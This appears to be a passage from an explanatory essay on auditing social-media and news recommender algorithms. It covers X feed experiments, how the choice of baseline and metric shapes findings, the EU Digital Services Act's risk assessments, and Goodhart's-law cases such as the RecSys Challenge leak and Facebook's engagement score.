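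These results could mean that people like angry tweets, so the researchers asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed (by 0.18). A company that measured only overall satisfaction would have missed the problem with political tweets.

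For the second baseline, the researchers scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and built a feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. The tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm again looked angrier, more partisan and more hostile than those in the baseline feed. The feed based on stated preferences was calmer mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It removed attacks on the reader's own side but kept about as many attacks on the other side as Twitter's algorithm showed.

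Whether Twitter's algorithm does better or worse therefore depends on the metric as well as the baseline. It does worse than both alternatives on hostility, but better on exposure to the other side than a feed based on what people say they want. How people felt about their opponents did not differ significantly between that stated-preference feed and the algorithm's feed.

The second baseline is also an imperfect measure of what people want. It came from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Many tweets also tied because there were only three possible scores. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random, hostility fell sharply without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side, so the tie-breaking rule determined whether the feed narrowed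 people's political exposure.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did a larger study of the same platform after its change of owner and name, *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. They ran two experiments at once for seven weeks with users in the United States. In one, some users of the chronological feed switched to the algorithmic feed, and in the other, some users of the algorithmic feed did the reverse.

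Switching the algorithm on led people to use X more and to adopt more conservative policy priorities. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), switching it off had little effect on people's views or the accounts they followed. In the feeds the researchers examined, the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted posts from traditional media.

The asymmetry arose because the algorithm had changed the baseline. People who saw the algorithm's selection began to follow conservative activists and kept following them after switching it off, so their chronological feed then contained the activists' posts too. Milli and colleagues had warned in their own study that a chronological feed may reflect an earlier algorithm's influence on whom a person follows.

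An auditor who tested only switching X's algorithm off might have concluded that it was politically harmless. Costa's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics Right*, an article from one of the researchers' universities, contrasts the X result with an experiment on Facebook during the 2020 election, where switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on political attitudes. The X result offers one way to reconcile the two experiments, though the platforms and years also differ.

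What an audit finds also depends on which outcome it measures. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* reports strong effects on opinions about current issues but none on which party people said they supported, so an audit that measured only party support would have found no effect.

The finding that X's algorithm demoted news outlets depends on the baseline, a chronological feed, which favours accounts that post often. If a newspaper posts 40 times a day and a friend posts once, the newspaper gets 40 times as many places in the feed. An algorithm that gave both equal space would appear to demote the newspaper. The finding shows that X's algorithm gave news outlets less space than recency alone would, but not how much space they should have had.

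### What European law asks platforms to assess

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 requires large platforms to consider such questions themselves. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year. Under Article 34, these risks include negative effects on the freedom and pluralism of the media, on civic discourse and on elections. Companies must consider how their recommender systems contribute to these risks, and take steps to reduce them. The rules do not cover a newspaper's recommender for its own articles, such as Ekstra Bladet's.

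The Act names constructs but does not define them in measurable terms. For example, it doesn't specify whether media pluralism means many outlets, many owners or many viewpoints. It prescribes no metric or baseline, and instead requires companies to consider how severe and how probable each risk is. The first risk reports, which platforms published in late 2024, largely follow this pattern. In them, companies rate the risks, describe their countermeasures and judge how much risk remains. A "medium" rating for civic discourse is an expert judgement about risk, and does not show what share of political posts in a feed came from news outlets or from each political side.

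Independent auditors then check whether the company has met its legal duties, and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. A platform could therefore receive a positive opinion for carefully assessing media pluralism even if its algorithm gave news outlets very little space.

The Act does help outsiders measure such things. It requires large platforms to offer a version of each recommender that does not use profiles of their users. This gives auditors a ready-made baseline, although the experiments on X show that it is not necessarily neutral. The Act also entitles approved researchers to request data for studying systemic risks. With data on what people saw, they could compute the share of news outlets or viewpoints in both versions and publish the difference.

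### When the metric becomes the target

The RecSys Challenge is a small, documented case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. The challenge ranked teams by AUC, and Kruse and colleagues report that teams raised their scores by using information from the future that had leaked into the data. A live recommender never has such information, so part of the winning accuracy would disappear in use. Heitz and colleagues tested neural models on data from the same newspaper and found AUCs of about 0.55, compared with almost 0.9 for the leading entries, though the leak may not explain the whole gap.

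In 2018 Facebook began to rank posts by a score for "meaningful social interactions", which gave extra weight to comments and shares. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that, according to the company's researchers, publishers and political parties had turned towards outrage because it did well under the new ranking. The score was named after a social value, but people also comment on posts that infuriate them, so giving comments more weight gave publishers and parties more reason to provoke anger.

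Users can learn to write what a recommender's algorithm rewards without trying to cheat, which is a reason to distrust short tests. Milli and colleagues point out that their comparison of the algorithmic and chronological feeds covers a single moment. If users have already adapted, the chronological feed also contains more of what the algorithm rewards, and the difference between the feeds understates the algorithm's influence.

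For viewpoint metrics, similar consequences are so far mostly predictions. On the imaginary front page with six government and four opposition mentions, two more opposition names would raise the balance score from 0.8 to 1 without adding an argument. If a re-ranker promoted pages with higher scores, editors would have a reason to add those names, and so would each publisher on a platform that collects articles from many publishers. The incentive is weaker when the metric is used only for evaluation, because the score then doesn't affect how many people see an article.

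Vrijenhoek predicts a different failure, which requires no dishonesty. Many re-rankers are "greedy", meaning they fill a list from the top, choosing for each position the article that brings the list closest to the target. If the target gives three parties 60%, 30% and 10% of the space, the first article will always be about the largest party, because that is the closest a single article can come to the target. Every list could score well even though every reader would see the same party at the top on every visit. An evaluator would notice this only by checking which party comes first across many lists.

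### Scores kept for show

A company can also compute a metric and then ignore it. Vrijenhoek's metrics are available as free code, including in the Informfully toolkit, and she warns that developers may run them without understanding them or deciding what to do about a bad score. She relates this to Munn's criticism of AI ethics, that companies can define their principles to suit themselves, treat them as a formality, and even use them to fend off regulation. This too is a warning about what could happen to diversity metrics. The problem documented at Ekstra Bladet was more innocent, in that workshop participants did not know what they could change if a number was too low.

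She replies that a published definition, unlike a vague principle, gives outsiders something to criticise even without access to the code. For example, if a newsroom writes that it compares the party names in its lists with those in its own output, a critic can point out that the score can't detect that a party is missing if the newsroom never covers it.

The argument is convincing about the definition, but a critic can't check the score from a description alone. That requires the recommendation lists and the labels. A description also doesn't show whether the company tried several metrics and published the most flattering one. To guard against that, a newsroom could announce its metric, baseline and the score it would consider a failure before it sees any results, then publish the scores at fixed intervals, including the bad ones.
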